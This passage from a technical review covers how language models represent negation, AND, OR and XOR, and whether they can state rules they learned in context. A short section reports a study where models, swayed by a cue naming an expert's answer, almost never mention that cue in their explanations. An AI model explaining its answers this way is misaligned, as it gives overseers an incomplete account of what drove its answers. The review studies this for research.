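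| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the fact that B is false | (¬A and ¬B), with A true and B false | False |
| Only the operator "or" | (¬A or ¬B), with A and B both true | False |
| Both the fact and the operator, or the finished result | (¬A or ¬B), with A true and B false | True |

Neither the fact nor the operator alone is enough to change the answer. Repeating the test at each layer would show where the model first combines the two, and repeating it on the MLP outputs would show whether the MLPs combine them.

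## The truth of compound sentences and the exclusive-or question

In the PropLogic-MI problems, a vector at the end of an expression could carry a fact, an operator or the finished result. Researchers who study ordinary factual sentences look for the finished result directly, by testing whether the vector at the final full stop of "The city of Paris is not in France" shows that the sentence is false. If it does, the model has computed an XOR of whether Paris is in France and whether the sentence contains "not".

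### Negation as a linear map in a recurrent network

In an early study of this kind, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, to play a communication game. The network was not a language model, and its training included no human language. In the game, a speaker is given up to 20 objects with the targets marked and sends a message, which is a vector of 64 numbers. A listener is given the message and the unmarked objects and has to pick out the targets.

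People had played the same game in words, with descriptions such as "all the pieces that are not tan arches". Andreas and Klein treated a message and a description as equivalent if both picked out the same objects in many other scenes. This let them find pairs of messages with opposite meanings, and they fitted a single matrix N to map one message in each pair to the other, so that Nf ≈ f′. For "and" and "or", they fitted one matrix M per operator so that Mf + Mf′ approximated the message for the combined description.

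The table shows how often the listener's response to a transformed message matched the logical prediction. In the last column, a match requires agreement on every object in every sampled scene.

| Operator | Single objects (%) | Whole scenes (%) | All sampled scenes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NOT | 97 | 81 | 45 |
| OR | 92 | 54 | 19 |
| AND | 90 | 56 | 37 |

The 90% for AND is less impressive than it looks, because a simple rival theory, that the listener accepts only exact copies of the original targets, already predicted 81% of the decisions about single objects. The same theory predicted 58% for OR and 50% for NOT.

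Negation roughly mirrored each message through a central point, a linear operation, so the network represented opposite meanings in a regular way. But Andreas and Klein applied the matrix themselves, so their result does not show that the network computes negation this way when it plays the game.

### Why early truth directions failed on "not"

The corresponding research on language models studies truth directions, which are directions in a model's internal space along which true and false statements separate. Researchers find one by training a linear probe on the residual stream at the final full stop of statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France".

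Early classifiers of this kind did well on new affirmative statements but failed when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested them on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation based on two directions. They used statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary, and made a negated version of each by inserting "not". In layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, they approximated each vector as

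vector ≈ average for its topic and sentence type + t·G + t·p·P

Here t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, while p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction P points from false to true for affirmative sentences, but from true to false for negated ones.

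P represents the truth of the base claim, which is the sentence without its "not", while G represents the truth of the whole sentence. This is because the product t·p is +1 exactly when the base claim is true. For example, t and p are both −1 for "Paris is not in France", so t·p is +1, which matches the true base claim "Paris is in France".

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot tell the two apart. True and false affirmative sentences differ along G + P, so the probe will point roughly that way. True and false negated sentences differ along G − P. How well the probe separates them depends on

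(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If G is longer than P, the probe still works on negated sentences. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if P is longer, it gets negated sentences backwards.

Bürger and colleagues learned G and P from five topics and tested them on the sixth. G classified both affirmative and negated sentences well. P classified affirmative sentences well but got nearly all the negated ones wrong, as expected if it tracks whether the claim is true before negation. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated only along G, so the model doesn't seem to represent them as either affirmative or negated.

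### The truth direction changes from layer to layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They evaluated probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

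A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on that kind of statement from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but in the middle layers it worked on both. The two directions change places over the same stretch of the model:

| Layer | Truth-related variance along P | Truth-related variance along G |
| --- | --- | --- |
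| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | larger than P's share |

The expression |G|² − |P|² predicts this pattern of reversal while P is larger and success once G is larger. The two are about equal at layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues did their main analysis. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the computation. The timing also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that attention carries negation to the last position around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B.

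Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as detecting sentence polarity, but the training sentences were all affirmative, so polarity could not have separated them. A more exact reading is that the early layers have not yet applied "not" and represent either whether the base claim is true or just whether words like "Paris" and "France" go together. These experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

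The direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the new truth directions for simple facts and negations were nearly at right angles to the old ones.

### Do stronger models have more consistent truth directions?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures on negation to the models rather than to the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each topic and tested them on the negated versions.

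| Model | Topics, out of 6, on which probes carried over to negation |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, so 0.51 counted as much as 0.99. The choice of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. They conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models.

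The choice of layer could explain part of this trend. They probed each model only at the layer where true and false statements separated most clearly. In the 7B and 8B models this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues later found G and P evenly matched in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A small difference between models in when G overtakes P could then determine whether a topic passes. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes transferred well among simple facts, negations and conjunctions in all four models they tested, including the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Gemma-2 is newer than Llama-2-7B, so it may be a better model. Probing the later layers of Llama-2-7B would show whether it lacks a consistent truth direction or forms one later.

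### Truth directions for "and" and "or"

Truth directions learned from single claims also carry over to compound sentences, at least by the measures in these studies. Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative and negated claims, then tested them on sentences of the form "It is the case both that… and that…" and "It is the case either that… or that…". All the probes scored above 0.5. They did noticeably better on "and" than on "or" for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary.

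Bürger and colleagues found no third important direction beside G and P when they added compound sentences. They did find some extra structure, but it accounted for little of the variance. After they removed G and P from the training vectors, a direction learned from single claims no longer worked on compound sentences, while one learned from data that also included "and" sentences worked on both "and" and "or" sentences. Their classifier, trained on single claims, averaged 75.1% accuracy on compound sentences.

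Neither result shows that the model has computed AND or OR, because much simpler signals would score well. Bürger and colleagues built each "and" sentence from two independent claims, each true about 71% of the time, so about half of the sentences are true. A signal that perfectly tracked the truth of the second claim and ignored the first would correctly classify about 79% of the "and" sentences and, for most topics, about 75% of the "or" sentences. Its AUROC would be 0.79 for "and" and 0.75 for "or", well above the threshold that Bao and colleagues used for success.

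A signal that counted the true claims would do even better. True "and" sentences contain two true claims, and false ones contain fewer. True "or" sentences contain at least one true claim, and false ones contain none. Within each set, the count therefore ranks every true sentence above every false one, giving an AUROC of 1 even if the model ignores the operator. AUROC misses the difference between AND and OR because they differ only in the threshold that separates true from false, and AUROC does not require a fixed threshold.

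A better test would use the same two claims, one true and one false, and change only the operator. "Paris is in France or Dortmund is in Spain" is true, but the same sentence with "and" is false. Both sentences contain one true claim, so a direction that consistently puts the "or" sentence on the true side and the "and" sentence on the false side would have to reflect the operator.

Another limitation is that most of the "or" sentences offer two incompatible possibilities, such as a city being in Malaysia or in Vietnam, so the two claims are never both true. OR and XOR give the same answer for these sentences, so the test cannot show which one the model follows.

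Poulis and colleagues found that these directions work less well for more than two claims. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is equivalent to an "and" sentence, and probes trained and tested on such sentences were almost perfect. With lists of three or more cities, the AUROC fell to about 0.8. A probe trained on the two-city sentences reached only 0.57 on lists of five. The model may be able to combine two claims about the same country without keeping a count.

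### Heads that respond to true and false statements

A truth direction may exist without affecting what the model writes, and Bao and colleagues did not test whether theirs had an effect. Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of such an effect in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, using an associative-recall task, in which the model has to look up one item by its link to another. In a typical prompt, Tom has a car, Lisa has a piano and John has a sweater, and the question is whether the person with the car is Lisa.

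In Vicuna-33B, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA, researchers found two "True heads" (L14H18 and L14H46) and two "False heads" (L14H0 and L15H51). These heads compare the pair in the question with the pairs in the context. The True heads activate when the pairs match, and the False heads activate when they do not. MLP layers later turn the signal into "Yes" or "No".

To test the heads, Ni and colleagues forced the appropriate type to attend in the expected way and switched off the other type. Average accuracy on three tasks rose by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B, using the corresponding heads in each model. The researchers used the correct answer to choose which heads to activate, so the gains show that these heads influence the answer but do not show that the model would activate the right ones without that information.

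Outside the original task, a small classifier given only the activity of the four Vicuna-33B heads reached about 86% accuracy on factual statements from a truth-direction dataset and 87% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Ni and colleagues conclude that the heads represent abstract notions of true and false. They did not analyze "and" and "or" sentences separately, so it is unclear whether the heads respond to the truth of the whole compound sentence or of one claim in it.

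### The truth of a negated sentence is an XOR

A sentence that may contain "not" is true when either its base claim is true or "not" is present, but not both.

| Sentence | Base claim true? | "Not" present? | Sentence true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is in Spain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the XOR of the two before it. NOT takes a single input, but a model that processes both kinds of sentence needs a second input to determine whether to apply it.

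No threshold neuron can compute this from the two inputs, and the proof is short. Suppose that a neuron with weights u and v and bias b is above zero exactly when XOR is true. The two true rows require

u + b > 0 and v + b > 0, so u + v + 2b > 0

The two false rows require

b ≤ 0 and u + v + b ≤ 0, so u + v + 2b ≤ 0

If a vector contained only one direction for the truth of the base claim and another for the presence of "not", no linear probe could read the truth of the sentence from it. A linear probe that succeeds on both affirmative and negated sentences is therefore evidence that the network has already combined the two inputs nonlinearly. This makes the growth of G in the middle layers more informative than an ordinary successful probe.

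The algebra is easier with +1 for true and −1 for false. The product ab is then +1 when a and b agree and −1 when they differ, so XOR is −ab. The other operators become:

| Operator | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| NOT a | −a |
| a AND b | (−1 + a + b + ab) / 2 |
| a OR b | (1 + a + b − ab) / 2 |
| a XOR b | −ab |

In fact, every Boolean function of two inputs has the form

f = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

There are 16 such functions, one for each way of filling in the four rows of a truth table. The coefficient of each term (1, a, b or ab) is the average of f times that term over the four rows. This works because any two of the terms agree in two rows and disagree in the other two, so each average isolates one coefficient. A network with separate directions for a, b and ab can therefore produce any of the 16 functions with a weighted sum and a constant. With only a and b, a threshold on a weighted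 sum can produce 14 of them, all except XOR and its opposite.

NOT is the only operator in the table that needs neither a product nor a constant. This may be one reason a linear map fitted negation so well in the network Andreas and Klein studied. Their maps for AND and OR could only add the two messages, so any product had to come from the listener.

The formula from Bürger and colleagues fits the same scheme. If c is the truth of the base claim, then t = c·p, so the weight on G is the product of two features and the weight on P is just one of them.

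### Do models represent XORs that they don't need?

Combining a claim with "not" is useful to a model. Sam Marks, who had built the city dataset with Max Tegmark, asked in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) whether models also represent XORs that have no obvious use. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that a model that linearly represents two features would tend to linearly represent their XOR too. Marks thought this absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah's suggestion.

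Marks took about 1,500 city statements and their negations, put "Alice" in front of half of them and "Bob" in front of the rest, and trained probes on layer 14 of Llama-2-13B. One probe was trained to identify the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'", a feature with no natural meaning. A probe for OR would get three of the four combinations right, so the baseline is 75% accuracy rather than 50%. The XOR probe had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, as did the probes for every other XOR that Marks tried, including the XOR of two words, "true" or "false" and "banana" or "shed", at the end of random text.

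Training appears to be essential for representing XOR. When Marks shuffled the weights of Llama-2-13B, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy.

Commenters on the post had less success. One tested the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in an unnamed model. Probes for the individual features exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached only 75%. Another found that XOR probes on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. The evidence therefore supports only a tendency in some models.

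A general law would also require more features than a model could easily hold or compute. If every XOR counts as a feature, so do XORs of XORs, and twenty basic features would give more than a million combinations. The residual stream of Llama-2-13B has 5,120 numbers per position. Superposition would ease the shortage of space, but the model would still have to compute all the combinations. Shah expects XORs to become fainter as they involve more features.

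### How an XOR can arise by accident

Shah divided the possible explanations into two kinds. The first is that the model computes XORs because later layers may need them. XORs with "not" could be especially useful, and the early layers cannot determine which others will be needed. The second is that XORs are a by-product of other computations.

A commenter called Hoagy suggested how the accident could happen. Suppose that a network represents feature a along a direction u, but that the direction shifts slightly with b. It writes a(u + v) when b is +1 and a(u − v) when b is −1. In both cases this equals

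a(u + b·v) = a·u + ab·v

The product ab now has its own direction, v, although no part of the network is dedicated to computing it. Attention could easily cause such a shift, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. A head that helps copy both features therefore has less weight left for a when it is also copying b.

If this account is right, accidental XORs should be faint, because v is only a small disturbance. Marks's results fit this, since "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third largest directions of variation in the data, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. Fabien Roger found further support in small random networks, where XORs appeared only if the inputs contained many copies of each feature. Trained language models may contain a lot of such redundancy. The accidental explanation seems more likely for pairs like "true" and "banana",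 though nobody in the discussion tested it directly in a language model.

### What extra XORs mean for probes

A probe can find an accidental XOR even though no later part of the model uses it. A probe could also find the truth of negated sentences without the model using it, but the size of G and its growth across layers make it less plausible that this representation is accidental.

XORs can also make a probe for an ordinary feature unreliable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on examples in which b is always +1. On those examples a and ab are identical, so the probe will point along u + v. When b changes to −1, the probe's success depends on |u|² − |v|², the same expression that determines how well a probe transfers from affirmative to negated sentences. If u and v are equally long, the probe's accuracy drops to chance. If v is a third as long as u, the gap between the two classes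 shrinks by only a fifth, and the probe still works.

Marks found that a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice" worked well on those beginning with "Bob", but a probe trained on affirmative statements transferred poorly to negated ones. The model apparently represents the XOR of truth and "Alice" only faintly, but it strongly represents the XOR of truth and "not", which is the truth value of the claim without "not".

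Methods that don't use truth labels are more vulnerable to this problem. The discussion began with experiments at Google DeepMind on a method that searches for a direction that assigns opposite values to two versions of a text, one ending in "true" and the other in "false". The researchers added "banana" to both versions of some texts and "shed" to both versions of the others. By Shah's account, the method could settle on the XOR of "false" and "banana". That direction assigns opposite values within every pair, as the method requires, but which version gets which value depends only on the added word.

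Researchers can reduce the risk by varying unrelated features in the training data, but they cannot vary every feature a model represents. Testing a probe on examples where those features take new values is more practical.

### One attention head cannot compute XOR, but two can

A model needs a nonlinear step to compute an XOR. MLP neurons or attention can provide it, but a single attention head is not enough in the simplest setting. That setting is a model with one attention layer, no MLP layer and no rescaling, whose input is two bits followed by an equals sign, such as "0 1 =". A head at the equals sign reads all three positions, and a linear probe there has to output the XOR of the bits.

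The head's output is a weighted average of three value vectors. The unnormalized weights are α(x) for the first bit, β(y) for the second and a constant γ for the equals sign, all positive. Each depends only on its own token, because the query comes from the equals sign and never changes. The head divides each weight by their total, Z = α(x) + β(y) + γ.

Let s(x, y) be the probe's score minus its threshold. Multiplying s by Z does not change its sign, since Z is positive, and it removes the division. What remains is a sum of separate terms:

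Z·s(x, y) = F(x) + H(y) + constant

The values for 00 and 11 add up to F(0) + F(1) + H(0) + H(1), and so do the values for 01 and 10. XOR requires the first two values to be negative and the other two to be positive, which is impossible because the two sums are equal.

With two heads, the probe can add outputs that have different divisors. One head can give each 0 an attention score of 1 and every other token a score of 0, while the other head does the same for 1s. The first head then writes the total attention weight on the 0s, and the second writes the total on the 1s.

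| Input | Head that favours 0s | Head that favours 1s | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 01 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Applying a threshold of 1 to the sum of the heads' outputs gives XOR. This works because each head's attention weights add up to 1, so the first matching bit adds 0.58 to the head's output but a second adds only 0.27. Two heads with one match each therefore produce a larger total than one head with two matches.

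One head is enough to compute AND or OR. The head that favours 1s outputs 0 when the input contains no 1s, 0.58 when it contains one and 0.84 when it contains two. A threshold of 0.3 on this output gives OR, and a threshold of 0.7 gives AND.

The impossibility result assumes a fixed query. In a deeper model, an earlier layer may have copied "not" to the query position, so that the query contains one of the inputs. A single head can then compute XOR by multiplying query and key, like the head in the earlier example that selected between two premises.

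## Whether a model can state the logical rule it has learned

A model that computes an XOR may be unable to state it in words. Researchers study this with tasks in which a model must work out a hidden rule from labelled examples, apply it to new cases and describe it.

### Learning what makes an object "wudsy"

In 2016 the psychologists Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman gave people many such tasks. Participants had to learn the meaning of an invented adjective, such as "wudsy", which might mean "blue or a circle". The objects came in three sizes, three colours and three shapes, which makes 27 kinds. Participants saw a set of up to five objects at a time, picked out the wudsy ones and then saw the correct answers. A full sequence had 25 sets, or about 75 objects.

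Piantadosi and colleagues compared participants' answers with those of Bayesian models, which assign probabilities to possible rules built from a fixed list of logical operators. They also asked participants to describe their rules, but the descriptions were usually much less specific than the rules they seemed to apply.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, described the objects in phrases such as "medium blue rectangle" and gave the task to language models. Of the 112 rules, 34 need only Boolean operators, while the rest involve comparisons such as "same shape as a yellow object". On the Boolean rules, GPT-4 correctly labelled 98.7% of the objects in the last quarter of each sequence, compared with 96.9% for Google's Gemma-7B and 93.2% for people. On the other rules, all three scored between 73 and 80%.

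### GPT-4's labels and its stated rules

In a second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its current rule before labelling each new set of objects. Loo and colleagues translated the stated rules into code to determine which labels each rule implied. The table compares GPT-4 with a Bayesian model on the 34 Boolean rules.

| Measure | GPT-4 (%) | Bayesian model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels, last quarter | 93.4 | 99.4 |
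| Earlier labels that the rule explains | 90.1 | 95.7 |
| New labels that agree with the rule | 96.3 | 90.2 |
| Final rules that are correct | 44.1 | 82.4 |

GPT-4 almost always labelled objects in line with its stated rule, but more than half of its final rules were wrong. A wrong rule can still give mostly correct labels, as some of GPT-4's final rules show:

| Hidden rule | GPT-4's rule | Earlier labels explained (%) |
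| --- | --- | --- |
| Not a circle | Triangle or rectangle | 100 |
| Blue or green | Green, or a blue triangle or rectangle | 95 |
| Blue or small | Small triangle or rectangle | 70 |
| Circle XOR blue | Large green circle or medium yellow circle | 71 |

The first of these is correct, although it replaces "not" with "or". The second is wrong only about blue circles, which are 3 of the 27 kinds of object. The 44.1% may be slightly too high, because a final rule counted as correct if it explained every label seen so far. One or two of the 27 kinds would typically not have appeared if the objects were drawn at random.

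GPT-4 failed on all three XOR rules. Its answer for "circle XOR blue" labels 17 of the 27 kinds correctly, while labelling everything "false" would get 15 right. XOR is a short rule only for a learner that has it as a basic operator. Written with AND, OR and NOT, it is (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). Longer rules seem to be harder for language models, since *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) found that the models learn numerical concepts more easily when the concepts have shorter logical descriptions.

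### Why agreement does not prove a shared cause

Loo and colleagues argue that the simplest explanation for the 96.3% agreement is a common representation behind the rule and the labels. But agreement could also arise in other ways:

- The model writes a rule and then reads the labels off it.
- The model writes a label and then looks for a rule that fits it.
- The model works out the rule and the labels separately from the same examples, and gets both mostly right.

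Even if GPT-4 inferred its labels and its rules separately, that would probably not explain all of the agreement between them. If its labels were right 93.4% of the time, its rules gave the right label 90.1% of the time, and the errors were independent, the two would agree on about 85% of objects. Difficult objects would raise that figure by causing errors in both, but probably not to the observed 96.3%.

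A more serious possibility is that GPT-4 read the labels off its stated rule, since it wrote the rule first and could refer to it while labelling. The stated rule would then cause the labels, but only because the researchers had asked GPT-4 to state it. GPT-4 labelled more accurately without having to state a rule (98.7%, against 93.4%), so the request may have changed how it did the task.

A model's explanation can also fit its answer but leave out what caused that answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told three small models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option on multiple-choice questions. This made the models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When they explained their answers afterwards, they gave the expert as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases. A model could still use the expert's choice while writing its explanation without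 mentioning it, so the omission does not prove that the explanation was independent of that information. Researchers have to intervene inside the model to find out whether the answer and the explanation share a cause.

### Patching the label in a small Llama model

Daniel Kang attempted this for the wudsy task in *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models*, an unfinished undergraduate thesis in Brown University's *Undergraduate Honors Theses* for 2025.

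Kang first looked for an open model that could both label objects and state rules. Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B did better than GPT-4, while the smaller Llama and Gemma models did poorly on the combined task, although they labelled well when that was their only task. The comparison of stated rules is rough because ChatGPT graded the open models' rules, apparently as right or wrong, whereas GPT-4 received partial credit for each label a rule explained. Partial credit should favour GPT-4, so it would not explain the Llama models' lead, but errors in ChatGPT's grading could.

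The patching experiments nevertheless used a small model, which the thesis calls "Llama 3.1 7b", presumably the 8-billion-parameter version. The model labelled a test object and then stated its rule. In a second, flipped run, Kang altered the vectors of the example labels so that the model gave the test object the opposite label. Kang then copied internal values between the two runs at positions after the examples and before the answer. If one internal rule produced both the label and the stated rule, any patch that changed the label should also change the stated rule.

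Kang tested the rules "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", with one run for each. Some patches flipped the label, but none of them changed the stated rule. For "not a circle", the patches that flipped the label were in early layers, at the words describing the test object. Kang takes these results as strong evidence that no single representation causes both the label and the stated rule.

I think this conclusion goes too far, even apart from the tiny sample. Suppose the model stores one rule at the positions of the examples and uses it both to label the object and to write the description. Patching the test object could change the label without affecting the stored rule, which the model could still use to write the description. A stronger test would patch the example positions with values from a prompt that teaches a different rule, such as "blue and a circle", and check whether the labels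 of several objects and the stated rule both changed to match the new rule.

Two further experiments changed the prompt instead of the internals:

- Replacing the test object with another that should get the same label changed the stated rule about 80% of the time.
- Swapping the label the model had just written, for example from "False" to "True", changed the stated rule about 90% of the time.

The 80% figure needs a baseline, because a small model that struggles with the task might also change its rule after an irrelevant change in wording, and 15 examples may fit several rules. The 90% figure is better evidence that the model adjusts its rule to fit the label. But the swapped label is also new evidence about the rule, so a sensible learner might revise its rule too. The result shows that the label can influence the rule, but not that the model had no rule before it wrote the label.

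The 90% result also conflicts with the patching result. When a patch flips the label, the model writes the wrong label and then states its rule, just as it does after a swap. If the rule stays the same after a wrong label only 10% of the time, it should stay the same in both patched prompts only about 1% of the time. The thesis does not resolve this conflict, but the two experiments may have used different standards for what counts as a changed rule.

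Any repeat of the patching experiment would need a control for effects unrelated to the rule. Eftekharizadeh found one internal direction that seemed to carry the cue and had a large effect on the explanation, but a direction fitted the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. For the wudsy task, a suitable control would copy values from a prompt with different examples of the same rule.

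Kang left a second set of experiments unfinished, and no later version with their results appears to be public. They were meant to test whether a model computes "yellow XOR a circle" in one step or builds it from simpler operators. Both methods give the same labels, so Kang planned to search the model's internal space for the intermediate values. If the model builds XOR as (yellow OR circle) AND NOT (yellow AND circle), it should contain a value for "yellow AND circle". Copying that value from a green triangle to a yellow circle should change the circle's label from false to true, even though the correct label for both objects is false. Copying only the triangle's shape would have the same effect, so the test would also need to copy the value from objects such as a blue circle, which has the same shape as the yellow one.

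### Models that label better than their stated rules

When models label objects without first writing a rule, their labels can be much better than the rules they state. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each example had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and only a few affected the label. The models were given the form of the rule, which combined conditions by AND, by OR or by requiring at least m of them to hold. They had to work out the relevant attributes, the levels that counted and, where needed, the value of m. The 100 or 200 examples were enough to identify the rule uniquely, so ambiguous evidence could not explain a wrong answer.

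| Rule | Direct labels correct (%) | Labels from stated rule correct (%) | Levels correct for relevant attributes found (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 72–83 | 52–63 | 38–71 |
| OR | 69–80 | 50–51 | 5–24 |
| At least m | 67–73 | 51–53 | 21–39 |

The stated OR rules scored about 50%, which is no better than guessing because half of the test cases were true. No model identified exactly the right set of attributes, and most listed nearly every attribute. Adding unnecessary conditions to an OR rule makes it true of almost everything, which explains the score.

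Even when Liu and colleagues told the models which attributes mattered, the models recovered 19 to 84% of the AND rules but none of the OR rules. One likely reason is that the two operators require different evidence. Every true example of an AND rule meets all its conditions, so the true examples show which levels are allowed. A true example of an OR rule may meet only one condition, and its other attributes can then have any level. False examples of an OR rule are more informative because they fail every condition, so their levels can be ruled out. A model that relied mainly on true examples would allow too many levels, which was the most common error with levels.

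A model can label cases better than it states the rule, even if it has not learned the rule. *MIRAGE* (2024) found that models often label a new case by relying on similar examples, without finding the general rule. This can work well for cases close to the examples, but it can leave the model with no rule to state.

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) tested whether models could describe simple rules that their labels followed closely. The rules were about strings of words, such as "contains both 'ox' and 'frog'" and "does not contain 'pig'". When asked to describe the three rules that each model applied best, GPT-3 was correct 7% of the time and GPT-4 72%. Sherburn and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on ten rules until it labelled more than 90% of cases correctly, including cases altered to expose shortcuts, but it still described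 none of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. After it was also trained on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten.

More recently, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model than the four they had tested, to state rules of the "at least m" kind. The share of rules it stated correctly rose from 0% to 96%, but its direct labels fell from 64% correct to 50%, which is chance. Stating the rule was therefore not enough for correct labelling, though the training may simply have disrupted the model's ability to give a label at all. When they trained it on both tasks together, it stated 97% of the rules and labelled 98% of the cases correctly. The ability carried over to AND and OR rules, which were not in the training data. This shows that a fairly small model can learn both tasks, but not that it uses the same internal rule for them.

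These studies mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer errors. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests newer models on text games with hidden rules. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people.

### Parity and hidden true/false values

Parity tests whether a list contains an odd number of true values, and can be computed by chaining XOR over the list. In one task, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on short programs that import variables such as X1, X2 and X3 and print whether their sum is odd. Researchers then asked the model directly for the variables' values, which it had never seen during training.

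A single program gives little information about any one variable, but several together can determine them all. Suppose that X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. Adding X3 to the first sum leaves it odd, so X3 must be 0. X2 is then also 0, and X1 is 1. After training, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%. It had therefore combined evidence from many separate examples and could state the result without writing out any reasoning.

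The programs in this experiment already contained the parity formula and hid only the values, so the experiment does not test whether a model can name XOR. A separate task in *Connecting the Dots* hid the function. The model trained on the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, such as x + 14 and the remainder after dividing x by 2, and could then write definitions for most of the simple ones. A Boolean version would train a model on pairs of true/false inputs with their XOR, then ask it to define the operator.

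### Reading the rule from internal vectors

If a model cannot state its rule, another model might be able to read it from the first model's internal vectors. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained copies of language models to answer questions in ordinary language about such vectors. For the wudsy task, a researcher could ask such an oracle which rule the model was using and compare the reply with the model's own description.

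However, the oracle might infer the rule itself, because the vectors for the examples contain the objects and their labels, which are all a capable oracle needs to solve the task. A fairer test would give the oracle only the vectors at the test object and use cases where the model's labels follow a rule that differs from the correct one.

A failure to state the rule would not prove much either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in a vector and the oracle's ability to put it into words. An oracle's answer can also be too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which this was true of about half of the free-text answers.

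### Choosing "and" or "or" as the next word

When a model writes "blue or a circle", it must produce "or" rather than "and" at one particular position. We searched for a circuit study of this step and found none. The studies of how Llama produces "solid" after "not gas" and how GPT-2 produces the opposite truth word concern other output words, and the operator heads in Gemma-2-27B respond to an "and" or "or" already in the prompt.

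Studies of other connectives come close, but they supply the connective in the prompt. Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, changed the connective and traced how GPT-2 medium chose the continuation. For example, "Bob is hungry, so" leads to "he goes to the canteen", while "but" leads to "the canteen is closed". Patching about 200 connections restored roughly 90% of the model's normal preference. The connectives tested included "and". *For What Reason?* (2026) uses prompts with "so" or "yet" and measures the choice between "able" and "unable".

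*Where Reasoning Breaks* (Park and Lei, 2026) studied connectives that models write themselves, such as "therefore" and "however", but left out "and" and "or". In one set of logic problems, replacing a single connective with a random one turned 22.8% of correct solutions into wrong ones, compared with 13.0% for replacing another word the model was uncertain about. Changing the logical relation may not be the main cause of these errors, because swapping a connective for one of the same type, such as "but" for "however", had almost the same effect (21.7%). The paper did not identify the parts of the model that choose the connective.

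A circuit study of "and" and "or" would need prompts in which only the rule determines which word comes next. "Both" makes "and" likely and "either" makes "or" likely, whatever the rule, and familiar phrases such as "bread and butter" have a similar effect. To avoid this, two prompts could show the same objects with different labels, one set fitting "blue and a circle" and the other "blue or a circle". Both prompts would end with "The object is wudsy if it is blue", and the researcher would patch activations from one into the other and measure the logit of "or" minus the logit of "and". Applying the same patches while the model labels new objects would show whether the parts that affect the word choice also affect how the model applies the rule.

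## A small transformer trained to check Boolean formulas

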